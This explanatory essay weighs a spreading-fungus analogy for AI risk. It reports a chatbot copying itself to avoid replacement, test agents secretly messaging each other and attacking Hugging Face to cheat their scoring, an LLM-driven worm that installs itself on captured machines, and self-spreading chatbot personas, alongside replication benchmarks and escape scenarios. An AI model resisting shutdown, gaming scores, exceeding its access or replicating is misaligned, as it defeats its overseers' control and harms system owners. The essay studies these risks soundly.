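Requiring a known cause is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with the thirteenth, but the inference was reasonable, and he proposed an experiment to check it. Paul Bartha's more recent test requires a clearly stated link in the familiar case, such as a cause or a mathematical proof, and a reason to think the same link could hold in the new case. If the link depends on a feature that the new case lacks, the argument fails, even if many other features match.

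John Norton doubts that any general template can be used to judge analogies, because each analogy depends on particular facts that someone has to investigate. For AI, this suggests finding out how the systems work.

How much the analogy is meant to establish also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes giving a reason to take an idea seriously from making it probable to some degree. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* likewise separates predictive from conceptual analogical reasoning. The fungus easily shows that something can be deadly without malice, but predicting what AI systems will do requires much more.

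### Eight features compared

People who reason from the fungus tend to predict that an AI system, once loose, would spread, become impossible to recall, and cause a catastrophe. Three features of the fungus lead to that result. Each copy makes more copies, so the numbers grow. The copies eat things that people need, so the growth itself does the damage. The copies also scatter and need nothing from people, so nobody can recall them.

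| Feature | Spreading fungus | AI system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Spores grow without outside help | Computers can duplicate weights exactly, but a copy needs hardware to run | Partly shared |
| What it consumes | Crops, timber, flesh | Electricity and computing time | Different |
| Speed | Food, space and heat limit growth | Hardware and money limit the number of running copies | Undetermined |
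| Central control | None | One company, unless others obtain the weights | Varies |
| Variation and selection | Random mutation, then survival of what spreads | Training towards results that developers choose | Mostly different |
| Planning | None | Some, and possibly much more in future | Different |
| Dependence on human infrastructure | None | Chips, power, networks and repairs | Different |
| Means of stopping it | Fungicide, fire, quarantine | Switching off machines, closing accounts, mending software | Undetermined |

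AI systems most closely resemble a spreading fungus in that they can be copied. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit a terabyte of model weights in about thirteen minutes. Unlike a spore, which carries what it needs to start growing, the copied file does nothing until a person or program runs it on suitable hardware.

How fast running copies could multiply therefore depends largely on money. Suppose an escaped AI sold its work online and each copy earned 20% more than it cost to run. Ten copies could then pay for twelve, a reproduction number of 1.2. As more copies offered the same work, the price would fall, much as cells in a crowded colony use up the food around them. A system that stole its computing time would instead be limited by how many machines it could break into and how quickly their owners noticed. Nobody knows either limit for the most capable systems, so speed belongs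 to Hesse's neutral group.

Because AI systems and the fungus consume different things, an AI's growth does not necessarily cause more damage. Extra copies add to the harm only if they are doing something harmful. Both also need a scarce resource, but this similarity counts against the prediction, like the cold on Mars, because defenders can cut off the supply.

A much more powerful AI might take land and raw materials on a large scale. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* lists habitat destruction from mining, pollution and terraforming among the dangers of an advanced invader, and bases many of its examples on how people treat other species. People have wiped out species mostly by farming, building and hunting, so this danger resembles an expanding industry more than a spreading fungus.

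No patch of fungus directs the others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw every copy at once, but it can't do this to copies made from stolen or published weights. Copies can also exchange messages and divide up work, which patches of fungus on different continents cannot do. An AI system may therefore be much easier to control than a fungus or much better coordinated, depending on who holds the weights.

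A fungus spreads well because lineages that spread badly have died out. Developers train a language model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to what the training rewards. This does not directly favour copying unless somebody rewards it. Exact copies also do not mutate, so selection for spreading could begin only if copies escaped and people or programs kept altering them.

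Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with evolution more broadly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training will give AI systems aims as unpredictable as the tastes evolution gave humans, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that natural selection acts only on the genome, which doesn't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. They think training is more like learning in a brain. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

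This is a good reason to expect training to shape an AI's behaviour more closely than evolution shaped human behaviour. But developers may still not get what they want, because they may reward the wrong thing. Barnett and colleagues themselves count reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task, among the most plausible future risks.

The fungus is impossible to recall because it doesn't depend on people, whereas AI systems need people to supply power, cooling, network cables and new chips as old ones fail. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to end this dependence, which would make it like the fungus in this respect. It would have to run mines, factories and power plants without human help, or replace them with something like the nanomachines whose feasibility chemists dispute.

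An operator can switch off a known copy of an AI system in a known data centre within minutes. Hidden copies are harder to find, but one software update can close the same security hole on millions of machines, which no fungicide can match. Identical copies also share their weaknesses, so an input that disables one should disable most of the others. In this respect they resemble Ireland's potatoes more than the potato blight. Farmers grew the potatoes from pieces of older ones, which left much of the crop open to the same disease.

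Stopping an AI that had got loose would depend as much on institutions as on technology, and people have yet to make some of the necessary preparations. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out that diseases have mandatory reporting standards and well-known national and international bodies that receive the reports. The paper found no international law against developing or misusing dangerous AI systems, and argued that the risk was almost certainly growing far faster than the response.

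### Planning needs no reproduction

A fungus is dangerous because it reproduces. If its reproduction number fell to zero, it would stop spreading and do little harm. The usual argument about superintelligence, in which people stand in the way of a system's goal, does not depend on reproduction. A single system could deceive its operators, break into other systems or design a weapon without copying itself. It might make copies as a precaution, but copying would then be just one step in a plan.

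This difference is critical under Bartha's test. The fungus does harm by growing, and it grows by copying itself, whereas in the argument about superintelligence, harm comes from actions that the system selects because they serve its goal. An experiment in which an AI copied itself would therefore give that argument little support, and proof that copying was impossible would not refute it.

Anyone who expects an AI system to behave like a fungus will underestimate one that anticipates countermeasures. A farmer with a new fungicide can usually count on a good first season, because resistant strains become common only after the chemical has killed their competitors. An opponent that plans could learn about the fungicide during its development, then hide or persuade the farmer not to use it. It would also be harder to forecast. A fungus's growth last month is a fair guide to its growth next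 month, but a planner may stay quiet until it is ready to act, so a low count of incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

Someone who models AI on the fungus will overestimate an AI that depends on data centres. A spore can start again from a damp leaf, while an AI that loses its servers has to find others. People own those servers and pay for their electricity, so they can often notice unusual activity.

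These two errors apply to different systems, so they do not cancel out. The fungus exaggerates the danger from an AI agent that plans badly and runs on rented servers, but it would leave out the main danger from a superintelligence that had secured its own power and chips. For systems between these extremes, dependence on infrastructure could even be a protection. If hospitals and banks ran on the same data centres as an AI, shutting them down would be very disruptive, and an AI that plans could take people's reluctance to do so into account.

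### Does an AI have to care about surviving?

People disagree about whether an AI would resist being switched off. In a London lecture in July 2025, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton described a test in which researchers told a chatbot that they would replace it with a different version on another server. The chatbot copied itself to that server, and Hinton said that it really did not want to be shut down.

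Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay that argues against Hinton, compares the story with transcripts from Apollo Research, the organisation that ran the test. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy in the long term, whatever the consequences, and told it that nothing else mattered. They also gave it a company email explaining that the chatbot would be shut down because the company had abandoned that goal, and describing how the chatbot might copy itself. Hinton told the essayist that he had relied on a paragraph in a document Anthropic published about its Claude 4 models.

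The transcripts badly weaken the claim that chatbots want to survive as people do, but they do less harm to the argument Hinton gave when the essayist questioned him. He said any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people have given it. The instructions quoted in the essay set a goal and did not mention survival. The chatbot had information that a shutdown would defeat the goal, and it acted to prevent the shutdown, roughly as Hinton's argument predicts. But the instruction that nothing else mattered probably made a large difference, and few real assignments include one like it.

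Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the argument misunderstands intelligence. Someone who goes to fetch coffee does not start gathering the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop her. Mitchell agrees with the science fiction writer Ted Chiang that the imagined machine with one overriding goal is really a description of a large corporation. She also notes that nobody expects Sora, a program that generates videos, to fear being switched off, and thinks people suspect chatbots of this fear only because chatbots use language.

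The coffee example shows that having a goal does not by itself lead to a search for unlimited power, because people have many other aims and accept limits on how they pursue any one of them. Hinton's argument requires much less than unlimited power, since even someone fetching coffee will step out of the way of a car. The important questions are how single-mindedly a trained AI pursues its tasks and whether it accepts interruption, and researchers can test both. The comparison with Sora is weaker because Sora turns a request into a video and has few occasions to plan around a shutdown, while an AI agent working on a task for days may have many.

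Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, raises a more fundamental objection. He works in the tradition founded by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the term "autopoiesis", or self-creation, for the way a living cell continually makes its own parts, including its membrane. Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that a cell must open itself to take in food and energy but also close itself off to remain a distinct thing, and that these demands conflict. A cell handles the conflict by regulating what passes through its membrane according to its needs, so some things are good or bad for it.

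On this view, an AI could care about its survival only if it had a body, in the sense of parts that depend on one another and on the outside world and could fail at any time. Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't use them but can overheat if it does. Such a robot might ask to put off a task until tomorrow. A language model has nothing like this at stake, since what it writes has no effect on whether its weights continue to exist. The essay concludes that self-preservation has to be a system's core goal, and that Hinton is wrong to suppose it could be a subgoal.

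A fungus passes Di Paolo's test because it has a self-maintaining body, which feeds, repairs itself and dies if it fails to do so. An AI agent has no such body, but it can plan to some extent, which a fungus cannot.

An AI need not care about survival to do harm. A chess program has nothing at stake, but it moves its queen out of danger because losing the queen makes winning less likely. Self-preservation can therefore be a subgoal in the sense that matters for safety, which is how a system behaves. Mitchell, who accepts part of this argument, told Quanta Magazine that AI systems let loose in the world with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they were only role-playing.

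Di Paolo's distinction still matters in practice, because a system that protects itself only as a means to a goal should stop doing so when shutting down serves the goal better, for instance when a better model is ready to take over the same work. Developers could try to design goals that make shutdown acceptable, but they could not expect something that cared about its own survival above all to accept it. Di Paolo jokes that a truly autonomous robot would refuse to go to Mars because of the risk.

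### How comparisons affect policy

A comparison can influence people even when nobody presents it as an argument. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what unintended effects it has. *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) places his review among several attempts to classify AI metaphors.

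According to Maas, metaphors influence which inventions engineers pursue, which risks scholars study and regulators take up, and how lawmakers and courts treat a technology. For over a decade, for example, the American military treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. This widened the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

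The effect of a metaphor can be modest. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing. Those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures similar to those used in public health, but most of them still favoured tougher policing. Picturing AI as a fungus might similarly draw attention to quarantine and early detection and away from testing a system's goals, but it would probably not decide anyone's policy by itself.

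None of the 55 analogies is a fungus. The nearest compare AI to an organism, an evolutionary process or an alien. According to Maas, the alien analogy emphasises inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. People usually imagine aliens that can talk. In *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) quotes the neural network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski, who compared the arrival of language models to the sudden appearance of a space alien that could communicate in an eerily human way. A fungus is equally foreign but cannot deceive anyone, so the fungus analogy leaves out the feature that matters most to people who worry about planning.

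Maas does not ask people to give up metaphors, and says that in some sense a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable, but a prediction drawn from a metaphor can be false. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) gives a related warning about the "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning. The phrase correctly describes the task developers train a language model to do, but it is a poor guide to what the trained model can do.

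### The case against analogies, and the replies

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) goes further than Maas. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares with two others, argues that people often mistake these analogies for evidence. One of his examples resembles the fungus. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out. Barnett complains that such comparisons give the impression of a specific, credible model of AI when no such model exists.

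Barnett also thinks people choose analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming but could tear its keeper's face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows that an AI could be dangerous, but sees no reason to think it describes how AI systems will probably behave any better than the dog analogy does.

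Several readers defended analogies. David Manheim replied that the systems do not exist yet, so Barnett could not offer direct evidence about them either. Barnett had called his own expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which Manheim thought was a roundabout form of reasoning by analogy. Chris Leong argued that most people need something concrete. He suggested that writers compare their preferred analogy with a plausible rival and explain which fits better. He also defended the chimpanzee analogy as a reminder that appearances can deceive, because many people assume that good treatment will produce a well-behaved AI.

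Leong's suggestion is useful here, because comparing the fungus with a rival analogy, such as a corporation, quickly shows that the fungus does not plan. Manheim is right that any forecast of future AI extends something familiar. But some forecasts can draw on tests of existing systems, which the fungus analogy cannot do because the features the fungus shares with AI are mostly not the ones that would make AI dangerous.

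Barnett allows one use of analogies as evidence, which is to establish a base rate, meaning how often a given outcome occurs. This requires gathering every relevant case, not just those that suit a preferred picture. To estimate how often a self-copying thing gets out of control, a researcher would have to count the introduced species that died out as well as the chytrid fungus, and the computer worms that failed to spread as well as Stuxnet. Even then, the rate would describe things that copy themselves, almost none of which could plan.

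## Have real AI systems spread or copied themselves?

AI systems have copied themselves in controlled tests. Researchers have built a program that uses a language model to break into computers and install itself on them, and government testers have found that models are getting better at many of the steps self-replication requires. Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is of text spreading, such as the prompts that chatbot users passed around in 2025, which made other people's chatbots take on similar characters.

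### Four things that can spread

When people say an AI has spread, they may mean its model weights, an agent's small configuration files, text that prompts other models, or ordinary malicious code that a model directs. Each needs something different to run.

A small model's weights may fit on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI systems run on, while the largest models need many GPUs. An agent's configuration files, which hold its instructions, notes and tool settings, fit on almost any computer but do nothing without access to a model. If somebody copies these files to a second server, there are two agents but still only one set of weights, and the company that runs the model can stop both agents by closing an account.

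Text spreads if it prompts a model to produce more text of the same kind and a person or program passes the result on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on a prompt that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another. Malicious code runs on ordinary computers and doesn't need AI, as Stuxnet showed. But if a model directs the code, every infected machine must be able to reach a running model.

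A report that an AI has spread to twenty machines could mean that each machine holds a copy of its weights, or that each runs a small program that sends requests to one shared model. In the second case, defenders could disable all twenty programs by finding that model and shutting it down.

### When copying becomes an outbreak

Suppose each copy of a program tries twenty times to install itself on other computers, and 4% of the attempts succeed. Each copy then makes 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new copies on average, so the reproduction number is 0.8. One original leads to an average of 0.8 copies in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after that, and so on. The average total, including the original, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 copies before the outbreak ends.

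If 10% of the attempts succeed, the reproduction number is 2. The tenth generation would contain 1,024 copies on average, and growth would continue until suitable hosts ran out or defenders responded. A line started by a single original would still have about an 18% chance of dying out, because the original or its first few copies might fail to reproduce. Defenders could bring the number back down to 0.8 without blocking every attempt, by removing each copy after eight attempts instead of twenty.

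Small improvements matter most when each copy makes, on average, just under one new copy. Raising the success rate from 4.5% to 4.95% increases the average outbreak from ten copies to a hundred. A history of small outbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a slightly better program would also fail, but outbreaks that keep getting larger are a useful warning.

### Tests of the separate steps

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress towards self-replication with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. In these tests, a model has to do things like pass the identity checks that financial services require or buy computing time from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer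 of 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

These are success rates on separate, simplified tasks. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to obtain its weights, obtain computing power, install a copy and keep it running, all without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each step, and the steps were independent, it would succeed in about 13% of attempts, and it could try again after any failure that went unnoticed. The true rate for those models was probably lower, because they did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine.

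The AI Security Institute judged that the models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score on the tests would not show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being asked. The tests measure ability, but a model would also need a reason to use it, either a person's instructions or a goal that copying would serve.

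The results cover models released up to October 2025, so they are a year old. Because the scores rose so steeply, the results are better evidence of the direction of change than of what current models can do.

### A worm that adapts to its targets

In 2017, the worm WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. It relied on security flaws that its makers had chosen in advance, so repairing those flaws was enough to stop it. Guan's team built a worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine it encounters.

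The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 security flaws, took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven. The paper says the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws identified.

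Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in 2026, after the model's training data ended. With access to public information about these flaws, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. That is worrying because many organisations are slow to fix their systems. WannaCry, for example, used a flaw for which a fix had been available for months.

The network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and the researchers installed no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall. In issue 467 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark combines the success rates for finding a flaw, exploiting it and installing a copy, and gets about 37% for a complete attack. At twenty attempts per copy, that would give a reproduction number of 7.4. If only one machine in fifty had a usable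 flaw, the same worm would succeed in 0.74% of attempts, and its reproduction number would be about 0.15. The experiment doesn't show which reproduction number is closer to that of a worm on any real network.

The model also needed help to replicate. It kept making errors when it tried to install copies, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the installation and left the model to deal with problems. With those tools, it succeeded on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

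In the main experiment, the worm spread its agent program but not the model's weights. Small devices cannot run a language model, so the copies on them sent their queries to a model on a more powerful machine. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine with a GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers have therefore shown that the worm can spread and that it can set up its own model, but they have not demonstrated a week-long outbreak in which it had to find all its own computing power.

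The number of infected machines at first rose at a roughly steady rate rather than exponentially, then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. The network had only 33 machines, so it is hard to say how the worm would behave on one with thousands.

Guan and colleagues argue that the limits they found are specific to this prototype rather than to this type of threat. Most of the failures at the break-in stage came from faulty code, which better models would write less often, and the researchers gave the prototype no features for hiding from defenders. Their argument is fair for the model's weaknesses but less convincing for the missing defences, because defenders will have better models too. Clark expects an internet full of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release defensive agents that act like white blood cells.

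The worm shares one of the fungus's most troublesome features. The weights of its model are openly available, so no company can withdraw the model, and whoever released such a worm would pay nothing for the computing power it stole. But the prototype attacked computers because its makers told it to, not because it was misaligned.

### Seeds and spores

The closest thing to a spore that has spread among the public is text. Adele Lopez set out to study people who lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, September 2025), the resulting post, describes a wider pattern in which a chatbot's persona, the character it presents to its user, seemed to get people to create more personas like it.

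In a typical case, a ChatGPT user reported in April 2025 that the chatbot had "awakened". The persona claimed to be self-aware and often talked about spirals. The user began posting on Reddit on its behalf, and soon the chatbot was writing most of the posts. Many such users and their chatbots shared "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", collections of information about a persona that a user could load later to restore it, sometimes on another company's model. Most people kept their spores to themselves, but some shared them widely.

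A spore of this kind contains no model weights, so it needs a company's model to run on and usually a person to paste it in. Its spread therefore depends on what people do. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and got the right sort of persona about half the time. Suppose that one user's post leads four people to try a seed, half of them get a persona, and a quarter of those post seeds of their own. The reproduction number is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the seed dies out even though it works on the model half the time. Lopez's trial gives evidence only about how often a seed produces a persona. She did not measure how many people try a seed after seeing a post or how many of those who get a persona post their own.

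Lopez spent much of a month searching by hand, without AI, through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. This is a reasonable way to discover that something is happening, but it can't show how common it is. She put the number of people using ChatGPT each day at 190 million, so even several thousand cases would be a tiny share, and she couldn't count users who never posted. She lists heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether these traits make people susceptible or are just common among people who post in such forums.

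It is also hard to tell how much of the pattern was contagion. If one model tends to produce the same persona for many people, they will report similar experiences even if they never influenced one another. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase around the start of April, and she suspects that an update to ChatGPT 4o in late March was the main cause. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI retired that model for a few days before bringing it back after users campaigned for it. She also notes that some users were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were private insights, which she reads as a sign that the themes arose independently. This suggests that many of the cases came from a common source, one company's product. The seeds show that some transmission also occurred, but not how much.

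Lopez was unsure whether the personas were friends with understandable wishes, parasites, or the first clumsy steps of a hostile AI, and she thought more than one could be true. Her best guess was that the behaviour was mostly parasitic, but that it had emerged without a plan and the personas were not malicious. In her account, the effects on users ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one, and psychosis was uncommon.

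One reader objected that Lopez had described the texts without asking what they meant to the people who shared them. If they believed a conscious being needed their help, posting strange messages for it was an ordinary act of kindness, even if the belief was false. The reader compared the post to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. Another reader defended Lopez's approach, saying that personas that claim to be conscious will spread better whether or not the claim is true. The first replied that this explanation already relies on psychology, because it assumes people care about conscious beings and act on that concern.

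Lopez answered that a persona can be parasitic even if its user has good intentions. She imagined an ant infected with *Cordyceps*, a fungus that alters the behaviour of its insect hosts, feeling happy and wanting to share the feeling. She had left out details of users' delusions partly to avoid exposing individuals. She also said that many people were drawn in by an exaggerated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot encouraged.

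She is right that something can harm people who welcome it. But as the objection suggests, predicting the spread requires knowing how readers respond to a seed, because it stops with any reader who finds it boring, whereas a fungus infects an ant whatever the ant believes. She understandably protected users' privacy, but this means others cannot check her judgement that most cases were harmful.

### What the parasite comparison predicts

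*Persona Parasitology* (2026) takes Lopez's comparison literally enough to test it. The essay argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that passes between people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could sincerely wish its user well and still belong to a pattern that harms the user as it spreads, so talking to the persona would not reveal whether the pattern was harmful.

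In biology, a parasite that spreads by close contact usually does better if its host stays well enough to meet others, while one that survives outside the host can do more damage and still spread. The essay applies this to four ways that AI personas and other patterns could spread. A persona that spreads through long private relationships should be fairly mild, because it depends on the user coming back. One that spreads through public posts can be more harmful, as long as the user can still post. A pattern that spreads by getting into the training data of future models depends on the user only until the text is online. If AI systems pass patterns directly to one another, nothing in the process favours sparing humans, though the essay does not claim that the patterns would necessarily harm them.

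The essay therefore predicts that distinct strains should appear within about a year, each adapted to its own way of spreading and kind of user. Traits that help a persona spread, such as asking for continued existence or campaigning for AI rights, should last longer than decorative ones such as spirals. If companies suppress the personas, subtler versions should appear within months. Mild and severe cases should both persist while moderate ones become rarer, although this last prediction is more tentative.

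Unlike most writing that compares AI to a living thing, the essay states clearly what would count against its argument. If the personas still look much the same in late 2026, selection is probably weak, and if single personas commonly use several routes, the comparison is not much use. According to the essay, strains might take longer to appear if few people are affected, but parasitology would then be a poor guide to what happens next.

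Late 2026 has arrived, but the main prediction will be hard to judge fairly. Somebody would have to sample personas by the same rule at two dates, and Lopez's search did not follow a rule that others could repeat. The prediction about harm has the further problem that public and dramatic cases are the easiest to find, so personas that spread through public posts would look more harmful than private ones even if the theory were wrong.

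The essay also lists ways the comparison could fail. People can freely combine parts of different prompts, so strains may not stay distinct. Companies replace models every few months, which could wipe out a strain before it adapts, and they can change the conditions under which all strains spread. A language model can also try different approaches and keep what works, so strains could adapt without selection. Three parasitologists read the essay and found its parasitology broadly sensible, but their review is not evidence of how chatbots behave.

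### Hundreds of agents acting together

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without needing to copy themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models on cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them, usually those with impossible tasks, found an unauthorised way to leave messages for others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could cheat.

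The investigators were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their findings agree on the main points with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot".

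The number of agents on the message board grew as OpenAI launched more agents and they found the board. Text spread between them, including discoveries, requests and goals. During the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, although OpenAI reports that some refused and others objected to particular tactics. The agents never copied themselves, so anyone watching only for self-replication would have missed the attack.

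The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later test, the company found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure, so the incident is a poor measure of how often customers' agents would behave this way. But the incident does make the AI Security Institute's 2025 results less reassuring, because the agents obtained internet access and took control of outside servers, which are useful steps towards running a copy elsewhere.

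OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until 20 July, a week after most of it was over. The attack had slowed partly because the agents had found little that helped them cheat, and partly because many of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended. The end of a run would not have stopped agents that could install and restart themselves elsewhere.

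## Why do vivid stories distort estimates of risk?

Tests and incidents are a fairly new source of evidence about AI, and many people formed their first expectations from films. Eliezer Yudkowsky reports in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that more than half the time when he tries to bring up advanced AI, the first thing he hears is a mention of the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The fallacy, which he named in a 2003 talk, is drawing conclusions about the real world from things invented for a story. People who make this mistake seldom believe that the films are true, and the essay tries to explain how the films mislead them anyway.

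### How a story misleads people who don't believe it

Films are a biased sample of possible futures because writers choose stories that entertain. Yudkowsky begins with this bias, quoting Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes fight off an army of robots, but it would not be much fun to watch.

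Even after correcting for this bias, a story would still distort estimates because it follows a single line of events. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 45%, and leave 5% for possibilities too numerous to list. In Yudkowsky's parody of a novelist trying to do the same, the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A novelist can write an ignorant character but still has to decide what that character is holding. Someone writing about an alien fungus likewise has to decide whether bleach kills it, how fast it grows and whether anyone finds a cure. Each decision is a guess, but a short name such as "the alien fungus" makes the whole set feel like one assumption.

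In the essay, Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treats the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as so specific that it would need about 100 bits. Before any evidence, its odds are about one in 2¹⁰⁰, or one in 10³⁰. After 98 bits they would be one to four, and ten more bits would make them 256 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth considering, and someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped that step. Nobody can really count the bits in a film plot, but the reasoning applies to any very specific claim.

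A story also influences which questions people ask. *The Matrix* brings to mind a long war against marching machines, so people discuss who will win. They give less thought to how many different kinds of AI someone could build, or how much the outcome depends on starting conditions.

Finally, people remember fictional events much as they remember history. Those who had watched the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But when Yudkowsky suggests supposing that someone builds a very smart AI, people respond that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. The Borg of *Star Trek*, who are part human and part machine, have a similar effect. Although the Borg are fictional, viewers expect a computer link to the brain to make people as cold and pitiless as they are.

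Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. Someone had cited a Vernor Vinge character as a sign that such links would not increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional man's injuries as if they were real. He could properly cite only Vinge's decision to write the character that way, which might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast.

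So a story can have some weight as evidence of what its author thinks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the amount:

odds after learning of the story = odds before × *P*(story | danger is real) / *P*(story | danger is not real)

The fraction compares the probability that someone would write the story if the danger were real with the probability that someone would write it if the danger were not. Novelists write about killer fungi because readers find them frightening, and they would probably do so about equally often whether or not the danger were real. If so, the fraction is close to one, and the story should not change the estimate. A novel that a biologist based on her own calculations might change it a little, but readers would learn more from the calculations.

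The essay offers little evidence for its claims about psychology. It mentions that a brief glimpse of a word can affect people's estimates of probability, and suggests that a two-hour film could affect them more. Experiments on how people judge detailed descriptions test the idea more directly.

### Why detail makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second probability cannot be higher, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. But the average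 estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

This error, called the conjunction fallacy, is judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of the events alone. No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves, and we cannot tell from the results which group's estimate was worse. The mention of Poland may have made the 0.47% estimate too high. Or the forecasters who saw no story may have overlooked ways that relations could break down, making their estimate of 0.14% too low.

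Tversky and Kahneman got a similar result from 245 Canadian students. One group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. An earthquake in California is only one of many possible causes, so the second group gave a flood from one cause a higher probability than the first group gave a flood from any cause.

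Much of the effect seems to come from causal links between a story's details. In another test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers made the person over 55 a second, unrelated man, his age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and only 29% made the error, even though each fact was as common as before.

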